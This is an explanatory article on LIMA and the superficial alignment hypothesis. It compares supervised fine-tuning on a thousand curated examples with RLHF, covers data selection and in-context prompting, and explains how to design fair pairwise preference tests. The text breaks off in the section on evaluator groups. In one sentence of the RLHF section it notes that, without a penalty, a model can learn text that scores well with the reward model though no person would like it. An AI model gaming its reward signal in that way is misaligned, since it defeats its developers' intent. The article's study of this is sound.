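# Can a chatbot tuned on a thousand examples match one trained with large-scale human feedback, and how should human preference comparisons be judged?

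## How chatbots are tuned and compared

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models adapted for conversation, and developers build them in two stages. During pretraining, they fit the model to an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. Post-training is everything they do afterwards to turn the model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. Since ChatGPT appeared, post-training has usually relied on people who compare a model's answers and mark the better one. Researchers use the same kind of comparison to decide which of two finished chatbots is better.

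In 2023 researchers at Meta and three universities reported that tuning a chatbot might not require large-scale human feedback. They tuned a language model on 1,000 example answers, with no human comparisons in its training, and named it LIMA, for "Less Is More for Alignment" (alignment here means getting a model to behave as its users and developers intend). People who compared its answers with those of the leading chatbots often liked them as much or more. The significance of that result depends on how post-training changes a model and on what people's choices between two answers can measure.

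### From predicting text to answering questions

In pretraining, software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model that has learned grammar, facts and habits of argument, since all of these help predict the next token.

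GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, learned to predict the next word of internet text, not to carry out a user's task. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI gave this as one reason why the model could produce untruthful or harmful text. On the web, one request often follows another, as on a worksheet. So when a user asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model might well begin writing similar phrases, as Fortune (2022) reported.

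Lambert (2025) gives a fuller example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training. He gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completed it with George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the day of the week on which 2009 began. A post-trained model, Tülu 3 405B, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

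Both models had the president's name available, but their answers differed in form and in where they stopped. The LIMA argument starts from observations like this. This example is close to the easiest case for that argument, because pretraining on the web would supply a famous name.

### Examples, comparisons and checkable answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest remedy. Developers collect prompts, pair each with a good answer, and carry on training. The loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the same as in pretraining, but the procedure skips the tokens of the prompt so that the model learns to write answers and not questions. For a prompt x and an example answer made of the tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on:

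loss = − log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

Each term in the loss shrinks as the model gives the example's next token a higher probability. For instance, raising a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6 reduces its term from 1.61 to 0.51 (in natural logarithms). The examples also include markers showing where the user's message ends and where the reply begins and ends, from which the model learns to stop when its answer is complete.

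SFT teaches a model by imitation, which has limits. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, liken it to behaviour cloning, an older technique in which a machine copies an expert's recorded actions. During training the model always continues the expert's text, but in use it continues its own, so a small mistake can lead it into situations that no example covers, and the errors compound. SFT also never shows the model a bad answer as something to avoid.

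Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model using answers that the model itself produces. The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as labelers and trained the models in three steps.

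The labelers first wrote demonstrations, and the team tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts by ordinary SFT. Next the labelers ranked between four and nine of the models' answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model is a language model that puts out a single number for an answer in place of text, and its training pushes the number for the preferred answer above the number for the rejected one. In the last step the tuned model wrote answers to some 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the parameters so that high-scoring answers became more likely. Leaving aside an optional term that mixes in pretraining text, the model was to maximise, on average,

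r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the probability that the model now gives to that answer, and π₀ is the probability that the SFT model gave it at the start. The second term penalizes drift from the SFT model. If an answer has become ten times as likely as before, the penalty is 2.3 times β, and the answer needs a higher score to offset it. The reward model only approximates what the labelers prefer, so without a penalty like this the model can learn to produce text that scores well but that no person would like.

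The human work was large compared with LIMA's, though perhaps smaller than the phrase "large-scale human feedback" suggests. The ranking step covered about 33,000 prompts. Four answers give 6 pairs to compare and nine give 36, so if every prompt had four to nine ranked answers, the reward model was trained on between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons.

A newer method trains chatbots without a human judge. *Tulu 3* (2024) named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The model gets a fixed reward for a correct answer to a mathematics problem, for example, and zero for a wrong one, however appealing. The method only works where a program can check the answer, which excludes most advice, conversation and creative writing, so developers now tend to combine it with SFT and preference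 training. *LIMA* appeared in 2023, when post-training mostly meant SFT and RLHF, so its claims about what post-training can add predate the spread of this method.

### How votes become scores

In a pairwise preference test, a judge sees one prompt and two answers, without knowing which chatbot wrote which, and says which answer is better or that neither is. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that they ask for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because a large crowd will not apply one grading scale consistently, but almost anyone can pick the better of two answers. Visitors to their public website, also called Chatbot Arena, write their own prompts, and the platform picks the two models. The voting screen has four buttons, for A, B, a tie and "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026), and the models' names appear only after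 the vote.

With two chatbots one can simply count. With fifty, most of which have met only some of the others, a ranking needs a statistical model, and the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor one score. If A has score a and B has score b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

This S-shaped curve is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give each chatbot a 50% chance of winning, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only differences count, so adding five points to every chatbot's score leaves these chances unchanged. To rank the chatbots, a statistician finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable.

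The reward model in RLHF uses the same formula, but to compare single answers instead of chatbots. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a chatbot on a voting site is compared with others thousands of times, while an answer in a reward model's training data is typically compared with another answer once. The reward model therefore has to learn from the text what makes answers win.

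RLHF trains a model on the kind of judgment that the preference test later uses to grade it, even when the judges are different people. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team did, so preferences learned from one group carried over to another, at least among contractors from the same suppliers. This gives RLHF models an advantage in the test, which makes it more impressive that LIMA holds its own against them without training on human comparisons. But whatever judges tend to overlook is neglected both in training the RLHF model and in the test. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking and Blunsom (2023) found that factual accuracy is one of the things that preference scores under-represent.

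Human preference votes can be a poor measure of how much knowledge a model has stored. Labelers preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion, though the smaller model probably had not stored more knowledge.

### The claim and the reply

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied SFT alone to LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta, to produce a model also called LIMA. Their judges preferred LIMA's answer, or found neither answer significantly better, in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. The researchers took these results as strong support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining" and that alignment teaches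 it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If so, they wrote, one could "sufficiently tune" a base model with "a rather small set of examples".

The superficial alignment hypothesis is separate from its corollary, and only the corollary is a claim about a thousand examples. OpenAI had already taken a position close to the hypothesis in January 2022, when it described RLHF as a way to "unlock" capabilities that GPT-3 already had, using under 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. It still used RLHF. Someone can believe that nearly all of a chatbot's capabilities come from pretraining and still think that drawing them out takes a lot of work. This is roughly Lambert's view. He holds that base models set most of a chatbot's potential, but he calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can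 raise a base model's scores across a whole range of reasoning tests, and he doubts that those gains are just a change of format.

Cleo Nardo's *MetaAI* (2023), a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that the experiment could not support the hypothesis, though Nardo would have liked it to be true. The team had run no standard benchmark tests, so nobody could tell whether LIMA's answers were accurate. The headline percentages combined LIMA's wins with cases where judges saw no significant difference. Nardo also argued that RLHF exists to make harmful or false answers rarer, an effect that counting preferences on ordinary prompts would hardly detect. One commenter found the critique overstated, since benchmarks are flawed too (for example, test questions leak into training data) and GPT-4 was the hardest opponent available. Nardo's concession that the LIMA team never defined "sufficiently",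 and may have had a lower standard in mind, matters more than most of the objections.

*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) attributes years of arguments in which people talked past each other to the hypothesis's lack of a precise definition. It proposes measuring the length of the program needed to get a given level of performance from a model. That program often runs to megabytes or more for a base model, but less than a kilobyte can be enough after post-training. On this reading, pretraining makes the performance reachable and post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach it, which is a contribution even if it adds no new knowledge. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a more mixed result from tests of whether models can tell that an AI wrote a text. The hypothesis held for the models' internal representation of the text but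 not for the models as a whole, because in some of them post-training reduced the information available at the point where the model gives its answer.

### Four meanings of "match"

Much of Nardo's disagreement with Zhou and colleagues is about what it would mean for LIMA to match a chatbot trained with RLHF. In the weakest sense, LIMA matches if people prefer its answers as often as the other chatbot's. A blind pairwise test measures this directly, and this is the sense of matching for which the LIMA figures provide evidence.

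LIMA might also match a rival in accuracy. Testing this requires questions with known answers, or code that can be checked against a specification, and a grader who ignores tone. A judge who cannot check a tax rule or a proof may well vote for the answer that reads better.

Safety and reliability depend on how often and how badly a model fails, so they need a different test. Nardo imagines a chatbot that gives slightly better answers than its rival but spews abuse at the user one time in ten. That chatbot could win a preference test comfortably. To catch the problem, testers have to sample many answers to each prompt, include prompts written to provoke failures, and give every chatbot the same prompts.

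The remaining sense of the question is whether small-data tuning does as well as RLHF when both start from the same base model. The headline figures provide very little evidence on this. Google built Bard on its own base model, PaLM, and OpenAI built DaVinci003 and GPT-4 on its own models, so a vote between LIMA and any of them compares both base models and tuning methods. LIMA's lead over DaVinci003 could come from better tuning or a better base model. The only opponent that shared LIMA's base model was a version of Alpaca, which the team tuned by SFT on 52,000 examples, without RLHF. A same-base comparison would tune one copy of a base model on a thousand examples and another with RLHF, then test both for preference, accuracy and safety.

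## How to tune a model on about a thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues chose LIMA's thousand examples to make the prompts as varied as possible while making the answers all read as if the same helpful assistant had written them. The web has plenty of good answers, but they are written in many styles, so the team had to select and trim some and write others. They say the main limitation of their approach is that this work takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up.

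### Where the examples came from

| Source | Examples | Average answer, in tokens | How the team chose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | Votes, then automatic filters |
| Stack Exchange, other topics | 200 | 530 | Votes, then automatic filters |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 | A random category, then an article |
| Reddit's WritingPrompts forum | 150 | 274 | By hand, from popular posts |
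| Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 | One example from each of 50 tasks |
| The researchers | 200 | 334 | They wrote prompts and answers |

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites on single topics, from programming to cooking. The team sampled so that the smaller sites were well represented, and chose high-scoring questions whose titles made sense on their own. They kept the top answer only if its score was at least 10. A program discarded answers outside the range of 1,200 to 4,096 characters, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. It removed links and images but kept lists and code blocks. Most of these filters removed signs that the text came from a forum. Votes were the only check on whether an answer was right.

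wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, needed less cleaning. The team used each title as the prompt and changed the usual opening, "This article...", to "The following answer...". Going by the average lengths, these articles are a fifth of the examples but about half of the text. Reddit needed more work because its users tend to vote for jokes, so the team picked stories and poems by hand.

The researchers kept the same tone across their own 200 examples. Many of the responses acknowledge the question before answering it, a format that improved the model in early trials. The researchers also included 13 toxic or malicious prompts, each paired with a full or partial refusal.

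### Training, and when to stop

The team used ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), running 15 epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 32 examples, for about 470 parameter updates. They added a new token to mark the end of each turn because the base model's end-of-text token already had a meaning from pretraining. They also used dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training to make it harder for the model to memorize its examples.

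With so few examples and so many passes, memorization is an obvious worry. Developers usually watch for it by measuring perplexity on text that they have kept out of training. For a held-out answer of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( SFT loss / n )

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Developers normally treat rising perplexity as a sign of overfitting and stop training. LIMA's perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose during training, but so did the grades ChatGPT gave its answers. One possible reason is that a prompt has many good answers, and a model that strongly favors one way of answering assigns low probability to another writer's wording, even if its own answer is fine.

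The team therefore ignored perplexity and chose by hand among copies of the model saved between the fifth and tenth epochs, using 50 prompts set aside for this. Because people kept the version they judged best, a little human preference did enter LIMA's training.

### What the ablations measured

Zhou and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that change one ingredient and hold the rest fixed, on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to find out which properties of the data mattered. Each tuned model wrote five answers to every test prompt, and GPT-3.5 graded the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6.

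Two of the experiments, one on diversity and one on quality, used training sets of 2,000 examples. In the diversity test, a model tuned on filtered Stack Exchange answers, which cover many kinds of question, scored significantly higher than one tuned on wikiHow, where every prompt asks how to do something. The researchers acknowledge that the two sites also differ in other ways. The quality test was better controlled because both sets came from Stack Exchange and only one was filtered. The model tuned on the filtered set scored 0.5 points higher.

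To test the effect of quantity, the team tuned models on larger and larger samples of filtered Stack Exchange data, up to a 16-fold increase, and the grades stayed flat. This experiment is the basis for "less is more" in the paper's title, but it supports a narrower claim. All the data came from one source, so the larger sets mostly held more of the same kinds of question and answer. Zhou and colleagues reasonably conclude that diversity matters more than quantity alone. However, they did not test increasing both together, which a developer with a larger budget would try.

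Another problem is that the grading scale rewards layout but doesn't measure accuracy. An answer that is relevant, complete, detailed and insightful but poorly organized gets a 5. To get a 6, it must also be easy to follow "by explicitly using headings, bullet points, or numbered lists". The filters had kept lists and removed short answers, so part of the half-point gain may come from the filters and the grader favoring the same layout. If a model can learn layout from 2,000 examples, we would expect its scores to level off after that, whether or not more examples would have kept improving its accuracy.

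The right number of examples depends on the size of the model. The team could tune the 7B model on 1,000 examples but found training more stable with at least 2,000, so the ablations start there.

### Six formats and thirty dialogues

Early versions of LIMA answered ordinary questions well but often failed when a prompt specified the structure of the answer, such as a summary in bullet points. The researchers added six training examples with formatting requirements, including a product page with set headings. The model then wrote a marketing plan with all the requested parts, though no training example contained a marketing plan. They tried only a few such prompts, so this evidence is mostly anecdotal.

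All of LIMA's original 1,000 training examples are single exchanges, and in 6 of 10 live conversations the model failed to follow the user's request within three turns. The researchers then wrote ten dialogues, adapted another 20 from Stack Exchange comments, and tuned the base model afresh on all 1,030 examples. In ten new conversations with the same opening prompts, the share of turns the researchers labeled excellent rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 of 42 turns to 1 of 46.

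Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned to converse in pretraining and needed only a little tuning to bring the ability out. That seems right, as 30 dialogues are very few from which to learn conversation from scratch. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers did the labeling themselves and used only ten conversations. The model could compete with commercial chatbots on single answers, yet it had been failing in more than a third of its conversational turns, which a preference test on single answers could not have detected.

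### Letting a program choose

Curating examples by hand is slow, and several groups have tried to automate it. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) started from the 52,002 examples used to tune Alpaca, with answers written by DaVinci003. They asked ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each answer from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. They tuned LLaMA on this subset with Alpaca's training script.

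GPT-4 compared the filtered model's answers with those of a model tuned on the full set, judging each pair in both orders because language models used as judges tend to favor one position. The filtered model did better on all four sets of test prompts, and also beat a model tuned on 9,000 randomly chosen examples. Three people then compared the 13B versions on 160 prompts, with the majority deciding. The filtered model won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, it scored 46.1%, slightly below the full-set model's 47.9%, but it was marginally ahead on three other benchmarks.

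Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, built a more elaborate selector, DEITA, which scores complexity and quality separately. To score complexity, they had ChatGPT rewrite a prompt five times, making it harder each time, and then rank all six versions together, because it had given most prompts nearly the same score when rating them one at a time. They then trained a small model to reproduce these scores. They built a quality scorer the same way, having ChatGPT improve an answer step by step. DEITA multiplies the two scores, sorts the whole pool by the result, and works down the list, skipping any example too similar to one it has already taken.

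The team tuned LLaMA 13B on each selection and tested the resulting models on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 grades the answers from 1 to 10. The model tuned on DEITA's 6,000 examples scored 6.46. The one tuned on an AlpaGasus-style selection of the same size scored 5.61, below the 5.84 for 6,000 random examples. The model tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples scored 4.29.

LIMA did poorly on that last figure, but the comparison favored the other sets. They had six times as many examples, drawn from a pool of 300,000, much of it conversations with ChatGPT. LIMA's thousand examples include no dialogues, while every MT-Bench question has a follow-up. Still, the figure shows that little of LIMA's success carries over automatically to a smaller base model and a different test.

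The simplest way to select examples is by length, which doesn't require a judge to score them. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, tuned Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. With GPT-4 as the judge, this model beat one tuned on LIMA's examples in 46.3% of comparisons and lost 28.3%. The two models wrote answers of similar length, so a GPT-4 bias toward long answers is unlikely to explain the result. In a separate study, human judges who were told to disregard length preferred the longest-answers model in 71% of 425 comparisons, but there it was compared with a model tuned on the full Alpaca set, not on LIMA's examples.

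However, the thousand longest examples do not consistently beat LIMA's data. With Llama-2-13B, they no longer beat it in the pairwise test. On MT-Bench, the two sets scored 3.96 and 3.95 with Llama-2-7B, and LIMA's set scored higher with Mistral-7B, 6.18 to 5.80.

The length rule and the AlpaGasus rule choose nearly opposite examples, yet each selection beats the full Alpaca set. GPT-3.5 gave most of the longest thousand examples a score of 3.5, so AlpaGasus would have thrown them away. All of these methods improve on Alpaca, which contains many wrong or irrelevant answers, but none has isolated what makes an example good. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear which properties of a training set matter most.

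### When selection beats volume

AlpaGasus got worse when Chen and colleagues cut its data further. Models tuned on random subsets of 3,000 and 6,000 of the 9,000 selected examples did less well than the one tuned on all 9,000, and it took about 6,000 selected examples to match the model tuned on the original 52,000. So the gain came from removing bad examples rather than from having fewer examples, and more good ones still helped.

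Liu and colleagues found a different curve with DEITA. Tuning on about 3,000 selected examples worked as well as tuning on the entire pool of 300,000. As they added more examples, performance rose for a while, then declined. They attribute the decline to the limited number of good examples in even a good pool. Since DEITA selects the best examples first, every increase in size also lowers the average quality, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of size and quality.

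Work from 2025 and 2026 still finds data selection useful, but under more conditions. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), models tuned on a selected tenth of the data beat models tuned on all of it in nearly every evaluation, and this held for several selection methods. The best of the older methods varied by test. DEITA did better on a set of hard reasoning problems, while IFD, which scores examples by how hard the answer is for the model to predict, did better on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges open-ended answers.

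*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested selection methods at the scale developers now use, with pools of up to 6 million examples and selections of up to hundreds of thousands. Many methods that look good when picking 10,000 examples performed poorly as the selection grew. The study also cites earlier evidence that common methods do worse than random selection after accounting for the computing they use. Scoring 6 million examples with a language model is expensive, and a developer could spend that money on training with more data instead.

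Even so, the study suggests that selection may become particularly useful only at larger scales than earlier work typically used. Selection can also help when the pool is already fairly clean. Liu and colleagues considered DEITA's pool relatively high in quality, yet Mistral-7B scored 7.32 on MT-Bench when tuned on 10,000 examples that DEITA chose from it, compared with 5.89 when tuned on 10,000 random ones.

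### A prompt in place of training

If tuning mostly teaches format, a developer might be able to skip it and show the base model the format in the prompt. This is in-context learning, where the model picks up a pattern from examples in its input without any change to its parameters. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* treats both a prompt and a small training set as short programs that draw on what the base model already contains.

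In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first looked at where tuning changes a model's choice of words. They had Llama-2-7B-chat, Meta's tuned version of Llama-2-7B, answer 1,000 prompts. For each token in its answers, they gave the base model the same preceding text and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. The base model ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings.

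They see this as direct evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. It is good evidence that the two models share most of their knowledge, but the percentages make the effect of tuning look smaller than it is, because at every step the base model was continuing an answer the tuned model had begun. One changed token near the start can decide whether the answer is a refusal or a set of instructions, and everything after it then counts as unchanged.

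Their prompting method, URIAL, puts 1,011 tokens of general rules and three sample exchanges before the user's question. The sample answers open warmly, go through numbered points in detail and close with a summary. In one exchange, the user asks for ways to torture a friend, and the answer offers sympathy and safer suggestions. GPT-4 graded answers to 800 ordinary prompts from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including helpfulness and factuality, and ChatGPT graded the safety of answers to 200 harmful ones. Mistral-7B with URIAL averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its maker's tuned version. Llama-2-70B with URIAL scored 4.74, against 4.67 for the version Meta trained with RLHF. With the weaker Llama-2-7B, the RLHF version scored higher, 4.47 to 4.33.

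Three examples thus appeared to match RLHF on the same base model, a more striking result than LIMA's. It did not hold up well. The team behind the longest-answers baseline, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on MT-Bench with a wider range of base models:

| Base model | First turn: URIAL | First turn: official tuned version | Second turn: URIAL | Second turn: official tuned version |
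|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 | 8.06 | 5.55 | 7.21 |
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

On first turns, URIAL won only with Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, two of the models Lin and colleagues had used to make their case. It lost clearly with newer models, and on second turns it did worse with every model. Its early success may partly reflect weak official tuning. In the two Mistral rows, URIAL scored lower with the second version than with the first, while the official tuned model improved by 0.75 points on first turns. *RIDE* (2025) reports that a base model given better-designed sample answers can outperform its tuned counterpart, but it also compares Mistral-7B-v0.1 with its official tuned version, so the result could likewise mean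 that the prompt was good or that the company's tuning was poor.

Part of URIAL's performance came from the settings for generating text. Lin and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, to zero and penalized repetition. With those settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first turns with no prompt and 7.00 with URIAL. The content of the sample exchanges also mattered. When Zhao and colleagues paired the sample answers with the wrong questions, the score dropped to 5.04, lower than with no prompt.

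They also compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same data, using as few as 3 examples and as many as 4,000. With high-quality examples, the two methods performed almost equally well on first turns. Fine-tuning was clearly better on second turns. Prompting did worse there partly because the examples lacked multi-turn conversations, which was also a problem for LIMA. When the team put two-turn conversations into the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

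In languages with little training text, prompting achieves part of the improvement that tuning does. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested a family of models adapted to Basque. The base model's average score rose from 2.98 without examples to 3.99 with URIAL, while the tuned version scored 4.57. The prompted and tuned models were close on safety and quality of language. They differed most in the depth of their answers, which is hard to explain by format alone.

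### Choices, and how they go wrong

The most consequential choice is the base model. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao and colleagues tuned three base models on LIMA's thousand examples and got MT-Bench scores of 3.95 for Llama-2-7B, 5.18 for Llama-2-13B and 6.18 for Mistral-7B. Changing the training set moved any one base model's score by less than 1.5 points. A team with a weak base model may therefore gain more by switching to a better one than by spending months improving its data.

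Next, someone has to write the answers. People are slow and expensive, so most teams take them from an existing chatbot and inherit its mistakes. This also makes the comparison with RLHF less clear. DaVinci003, which wrote Alpaca's answers, was itself trained with RLHF. Even URIAL's three samples imitate the layout of ChatGPT's answers, a layout that Lin and colleagues suspect ChatGPT learned from human feedback. A model tuned on such data may need no preference votes, but it benefits from votes that another company collected. LIMA is a better test of doing without such votes, because people wrote its data.

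A selection rule can do worse than random selection. Liu and colleagues also tried their methods on a lower-quality pool of 100,000 examples, where 6,000 random picks scored 4.93 on MT-Bench. IFD, which had slightly beaten random selection on the good pool, scored 2.46. Choosing the examples that the base model predicted least well gave 1.89, apparently because this favored very short answers. A selector is worth comparing with a random sample of the same size, since tuning a second model takes little compute at this scale.

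Rules that take only the top-scoring examples can also narrow the data. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) compared this approach with taking half from the top and half at random, and the mixture did better in three of five instruction-tuning setups. However, it measured loss on held-out text, which may not reflect answer quality. LIMA's perplexity, which is computed from that loss, rose as its answers improved. Selection also can't add kinds of examples that the pool lacks. *LASER* (2025) scores each type of task separately to keep a balance, and it beat training on the full data in most settings, but it brought no significant gain when the pool leaned heavily toward two of seven categories.

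To decide when to stop training, you need prompts that resemble real use and someone to read the answers. Fifty prompts were enough for LIMA's team to choose a checkpoint, but single questions will not show whether a model fails in longer conversations. If the same people write the training examples and the test prompts, both are likely to have the same gaps.

Prompting avoids most of these decisions, and it suits a developer who wants a quick look at a new base model. Lin and colleagues themselves do not recommend it as a general replacement for tuning, and expect that code, mathematics and agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, may still require training. Prompting is also more sensitive to generation settings. When Zhao and colleagues varied them, the tuned Mistral model scored about the same throughout, while the base model with URIAL did much worse at a temperature of 1 with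 no limit on unlikely tokens.

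## Setting up a fair comparison between two chatbots

A developer can compare a tuned model with another chatbot by running a pairwise preference test, in which people see both chatbots' answers to the same prompts and vote for the one they prefer. The developer has to choose the other chatbot, the prompts, the voters and the wording of the question, and any of these choices can change the result.

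### Choosing the opponent

Which chatbot to compare against depends on what the developer wants to learn. A developer who wants to know whether users would switch to the new chatbot should compare it with the product they use now, however that product was built. To test whether a tuning method works, the developer should compare the new model with one that differs only in its tuning.

Zhou and colleagues compared LIMA with five other models, using answers they collected in April 2023. Four of these, DaVinci003, Bard, Claude and GPT-4, are commercial products built on their own base models, so they suit only the first question. Zhou and colleagues note that some of them may also have been tuned on millions of real user prompts, which makes LIMA's losses hard to interpret. Claude isn't a straightforward test of human feedback either, since Anthropic trained it with reinforcement learning from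 AI feedback, in which a language model supplies most of the judgments.

Alpaca 65B suits the second question because it is the only opponent with the same base model as LIMA. Voters preferred LIMA, which is decent evidence that its 1,000 examples were better than Alpaca's 52,000. This result is not evidence about RLHF, because neither model was trained with it.

### Where the prompts come from

The test used 300 prompts. Seventy were question titles from Reddit's AskReddit forum, and the researchers wrote the other 230. They had split into two groups, and each group wrote 250 prompts inspired by its members' interests or those of their friends. Group A's prompts went into training and development, and Group B's went into the test after the team removed about 20 it considered problematic.

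The researchers meant the split to keep the test independent of the training data, but they admit in a footnote that there was "significant contact between the groups" beforehand, and that the resulting shared assumptions are visible in the data. This could have favored LIMA, because its training examples and most of the test reflect what two groups of colleagues thought people ask a chatbot.

Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence on how much this mattered. They found that 43 of 50 random test prompts had a training example in a somewhat related format. They then graded LIMA on 20 prompts without one. It failed on 20% of these and gave excellent answers to 45%, compared with 12% and 50% on the random sample. With 20 prompts, the difference in failures amounts to one or two answers. The results show no sign that LIMA depended heavily on familiar formats, but the sample is too small to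 rule out a moderate advantage. The researchers also did this grading themselves and did not grade the opponents' answers.

Real users' messages would be more independent, but they don't always make good test items. Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020), in *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, compared ten chatbots on five sets of prompts and checked whether votes on each prompt tracked the overall result. Many prompts drawn at random from Twitter and film dialogue did little to separate good chatbots from bad ones. A set of 200 handwritten prompts worked better. Writing prompts by hand is therefore reasonable, as long as the writers had no part in creating the training data.

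### One answer or several

For the human study, Zhou and colleagues took one answer per prompt from each model. They sampled at a temperature of 0.7, so a second attempt could have produced a better or worse answer.

This is an efficient design for estimating an average. Suppose the test has n prompts and k pairs of answers for each. The variance of the average result is roughly

V(prompts) / n + V(answers) / (n · k)

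where V(prompts) is how much the result varies from prompt to prompt and V(answers) is how much it varies when the models answer the same prompt again. Sampling more answers shrinks only the second term, but adding prompts shrinks both. Someone who can pay for 1,500 votes will usually learn more from 1,500 prompts than from five pairs of answers to each of 300.

A comparison that uses one answer per prompt can easily miss the occasional bad failures that Nardo's critique was about. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an "unlucky sample during decoding" can often lead LIMA to a weak response, but their preference test could not measure how often this happens.

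### Hiding names and mixing the order

LIMA's voters saw two answers labeled A and B, without the models' names. The names are worth hiding, at least from language models acting as judges. Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, gave each judge every pair in both orders and counted how often it picked the same position both times. GPT-4 did this for 23% of pairs when the answers had neutral labels and 79% when they were labeled with the models' real names.

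The order of the answers matters for a similar reason. If one chatbot's answers always appear first, it benefits if voters tend to choose the first answer. Zhou and colleagues do not report whether they randomized the order. The effect on human voters may be small. In Koo and colleagues' human study, people showed order bias in about 20% of cases, while choosing at random would produce about 25%. Randomizing is still worthwhile because it is easy and keeps order from favoring either chatbot.

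### Who votes

Zhou and colleagues hired crowd workers for the main comparison. Crowd workers are cheap and have no stake in the result, but few can check a specialized answer. Experts can check such answers, though they cost more and may care about things that ordinary users don't. Researchers who built one of the chatbots know the task best, but they may recognize their own model's style and want it to win.

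Finch, Finch and Choi (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, tested how much the choice of judges matters. For conversations with the same four chatbots, they compared four groups of judges: crowd workers, chatbot developers who had not worked on those chatbots, students who had held the conversations, and students who only read them. Each group rated conversations from 1 to 5 and chose between two conversations at a time.

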